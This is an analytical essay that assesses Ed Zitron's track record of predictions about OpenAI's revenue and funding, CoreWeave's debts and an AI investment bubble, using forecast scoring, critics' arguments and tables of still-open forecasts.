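Zitron had one sound reason for predicting that OpenAI would miss its 2025 revenue projection. The projection included $3 billion from SoftBank, and he wrote that he would be "stunned" if SoftBank used that much. The audited accounts show that SoftBank paid $867 million. OpenAI reached its total anyway, so other customers must have more than made up the difference. The projections for later years can't be judged yet. To reach $125 billion in 2029, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 53% a year from 2026.

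Luu objects to Zitron's certainty even more than to his errors. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while someone who is 99% sure and wrong scores 0.98 and needs a long run of correct forecasts to make up for it. Luu thinks some of Zitron's wording implies more than 99.9999% certainty.

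Zitron joked about firing Pichai but never gave a probability. He may exaggerate for effect, but if so, readers can't tell from his tone which forecasts he would bet on.

### The collapse Zitron did not predict

A list of failed predictions that circulated on Reddit includes a claim that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and OpenAI did raise the money. Luu left this prediction out of his scoring because everyone expected OpenAI to spend more than it earned, and a company in that position has to raise money or fail.

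Zitron made the same argument in July 2024 in *How Does OpenAI Survive?* He wrote that he was not saying OpenAI "will for sure collapse", and predicted that it would raise another enormous round. He guessed that it would need $20 billion over two years to stay in business and another $20 billion to get any further. The warning was useful, and the estimate was, if anything, too low. By July 2026 OpenAI had received at least $50 billion from its $122 billion round alone.

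But some of the essay's other claims were wrong. Zitron thought it "very, very unlikely" that OpenAI could raise money on that scale more than once. OpenAI has since begun another round and collected the first $11 billion. He also wrote that OpenAI needed more than $10 billion of revenue a year to survive, and would have to "replace entire chunks of the labor force" to earn it. OpenAI passed $10 billion the next year, even though most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI on employment.

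Zitron also said OpenAI could survive only if the cost of running models fell hugely, and he doubted that this would happen in time. The cost did fall that much for models as good as GPT-4, but OpenAI still loses money because customers moved to newer models and used them far more.

### What Zitron got right

The Financial Times confirmed that Zitron's leaked OpenAI accounts were accurate, though Lovely could use them to argue against him. Zitron is more reliable when he has complete accounts than when he estimates missing numbers. In August 2025 he estimated that OpenAI had taken in $5.26 billion so far that year, which fits the audited total well. Three months later he replaced this with much lower figures, derived from what OpenAI had paid Microsoft. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble Vol. 2* uses the same method for 2024. It puts revenue at $2.469 billion or more and treats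 the gap between this and the reported $3.7 billion as suspicious, but the audited figure was $3.70 billion. He had calculated a minimum and mentioned some of the revenue it left out, but then treated it as an estimate of the total.

Zitron was early to see how many other companies depended on OpenAI's ability to raise money. He called CoreWeave a "time bomb" in March 2025 because of its debts and its reliance on OpenAI, and the next month he described OpenAI as a risk to the whole technology industry. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that if the largest cloud companies slowed their spending, borrowers across the supply chain could struggle to pay their debts. Zitron said this was exactly what he had been saying for years. The bank's warning was close to his own about the chain of debts, but he had predicted that returns would disappoint,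 while the bank described only what could happen if they did.

In the same newsletter, he forecast that from the third quarter of 2026 the cloud companies' capital expenditure would exceed their cash flow. This was mostly right. Capital expenditure exceeded cash flow at Alphabet and Meta in that quarter and at Amazon over the year to September, but probably not at Microsoft. He deserves credit for giving a date, but the forecast was not daring. The companies had already published most of their spending plans, and the Bank for International Settlements had just written that their commitments were outpacing their earnings and free cash flow.

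### Criticism from Piper and Heer

In April 2026, Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument that Zitron had repeatedly announced the bubble's end for two years, keeping the same conclusion while his evidence changed. In 2024 he argued that businesses hardly used AI, that it was too expensive, and that it would not improve. Piper had also thought a bubble plausible then. By 2026 the models were better and cheaper, and many more companies were paying for them. Zitron was now putting more weight on the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic were lying about their revenue. He compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. He said he had no proof but would bet that OpenAI was probably counting free tokens as sales.

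Piper's criticism is strong because Zitron's 2024 case depended on the prediction that AI would not get much better, which turned out to be false. People can change their arguments for good reasons, and a company can be in trouble for several reasons at once, but the failed prediction should have made Zitron less sure of a bubble until he found equally good evidence of another kind. Suspicion of fraud was not such evidence, and later figures count against it. OpenAI said in March that it was making $2 billion a month, and its first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion averages $1.9 billion a month. Anthropic's prospectus also supported the leaked revenue figures that Zitron had doubted.

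Piper also suggested that a sceptic would do better to ask whether coding alone could pay for all the planned data centres. American employers spend about $250 billion a year on the salaries of software engineers and testers, and she thought the answer was probably no if AI stopped improving. Zitron has since moved some way in this direction. His July arguments about OpenAI's commitments and the cloud providers' dependence on two customers are based on accounts and bank estimates, and would hold even if nobody had lied.

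Heer mainly criticises the media. He thinks journalists keep asking Zitron to play the AI sceptic when there are "far more qualified, sober, and accurate options", and that people remember Zitron's articles as more moderate than they are. There are certainly better guides to the debt, such as Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings paper, which gives the financial warning in more detail and also explains how the spending could pay off.

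Qualified people can also miss things. In October 2025, seven months after Zitron's essay on CoreWeave, the IMF's chief economist was still saying that debt was not financing the boom. Zitron also obtained the OpenAI accounts, which none of the better-qualified critics had published.

### Zitron's replies

When *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his wrong predictions, he brushed off the question by saying he had learned a lot in the two years since 2024, according to Heer, who criticised the interview as soft. Zitron had earlier told the radio programme *On the Media* "I feel it in my soul" when asked how he could be so certain of a collapse, according to the *Wired* profile excerpted by Longreads (2025).

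In July 2025, Zitron complained in Where's Your Ed At that sceptics have to prove themselves constantly while optimists do not. People often tell him that critics were wrong about Amazon, so he looked at a 1999 Barron's article that had doubted the company's prospects. He found its arguments fair for the time. Amazon had lost $125 million the year before on revenue of $610 million, and the article accepted that people would shop online but questioned whether Amazon would win. He added that if past mistakes disqualify people, the same rule should apply to those promoting AI.

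Luu agrees about the promoters. He had earlier reviewed predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Kurzweil's followers cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu checked the same predictions and found 7%. He points out, though, that the promoters' mistakes don't make Zitron's any smaller.

Zitron has also become more reluctant to date his predictions. In *AI Bubble 2027* (2025), he writes that he is "hesitant to make any direct timelines", and Luu quotes him saying that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". After simianwords posted a list of his failed predictions on the forum Hacker News, another commenter replied that nobody can time a bubble, so his data and analysis matter more. The commenter has a point, because an investor can be right that prices are too high and still be years early. But if a warning has no date,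 it can't be proved wrong, however long the boom lasts.

Vague wording causes the same problem. The list includes Zitron's 2024 statement that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". The person who compiled the list counted it as wrong because AI video has improved so much. A defender of Zitron took "fixed" to mean profitable, and counted it as right because OpenAI's video app, Sora, no longer exists.

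### Forecasts still open

*AI Bubble 2027* is more useful than most of Zitron's forecasts because it lists what would have to happen. Zitron expected the collapse to be complete around February 2027. He took the date from Jon Sakoda, a venture capitalist who calculated in August 2025 that investors would run out of money for AI in six quarters if they kept spending at the same rate. Zitron also thought it would be "nigh-on impossible" for OpenAI or Anthropic to go public, which Anthropic has now done. He wondered whether Microsoft's AI revenue had stopped growing, since Microsoft had not updated its annualised figure of $13 billion, but that figure was $37 billion by April 2026.

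| Forecast | Made | Due | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic fails, as part of a general AI collapse | August 2025 | Around February 2027 | OpenAI is raising $20 billion; Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing |
| CoreWeave fails | August 2025 | Around February 2027 | It has $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity |
| Annualised revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026 is "entirely fictional" | August 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic was at about $80 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI at about $50 billion at the end of November |
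| OpenAI will not reach $125 billion of revenue in 2029 | April 2025 | End of 2029 | About $35 billion in 2026 |
| Without "insane financialization", language models are a $30 billion-a-year industry | By September 2026 | None | OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $130 billion a year |

OpenAI is very unlikely to fail by February 2027. Its adjusted operating loss is about $11 billion a quarter, and it has just raised that much in the first part of its new round. A failure later in 2027 would be more plausible if investors lost interest and the share listing fell through. CoreWeave is in more danger because it has so little equity, but it has already survived the first 15 months of the 18-month period Zitron was writing about.

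Zitron will probably be right about the revenue target in the third row, which comes from *what happens if openai dies* in Where's Your Ed At. If Anthropic keeps growing at 7% a month, it will end the year at about $92 billion.

The $30 billion figure is the hardest to judge because it is Zitron's estimate of the sales that would remain if investors stopped covering the industry's losses. Actual sales are more than four times as high. Anthropic alone took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and came close to covering its costs in the third quarter. For the whole industry to shrink to $30 billion, a large share of its customers would have to leave or spend far less, even at prices near what the service costs to provide. Some customers would do so because they are start-ups that depend on investors' money, but Zitron has not shown that most would.

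### How much a poor record should count

A bad forecaster can still report a true fact. How much the record matters depends on how good the evidence is. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by *k*, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a reader gives a new claim an 80% chance of being true when it comes from someone with a good record, and 30% when it comes from someone with a poor one.

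| Chance that the claim is true | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the evidence | 80% | 30% |
| After weak evidence (*k* = 2) | 89% | 46% |
| After strong evidence (*k* = 50) | 99.5% | 96% |

Zitron's forecasting record hardly matters when the evidence for a claim is strong, as it is for figures in company filings and for the leaked accounts that the Financial Times confirmed. But nobody can look up whether OpenAI will fail in 2027. When the evidence is that weak, his record matters a great deal, and a reader who has only his word should give the prediction little weight.

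Many of his claims fall between these two. His figures may be correct but the sum wrong, as in his spreadsheet of Anthropic's revenue, which anyone who opened it could check. His omissions are harder to notice. A reader could have confirmed his figure for falling visits to Facebook's website, for example, without learning that Meta's own figures pointed the other way. Zitron's record is a good reason to look for missing figures even when the ones he gives are right.

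That takes time. Luu estimates that he would need 30 to 60 minutes to refute 90 seconds of one talk, even with all the facts at hand. Most readers will check only a few claims, so the most useful ones to check are those the conclusion depends on. The argument that the cloud companies rely too heavily on OpenAI depends partly on OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft put that share at about 45% in January, and the figure doesn't depend on Zitron's forecasting record.
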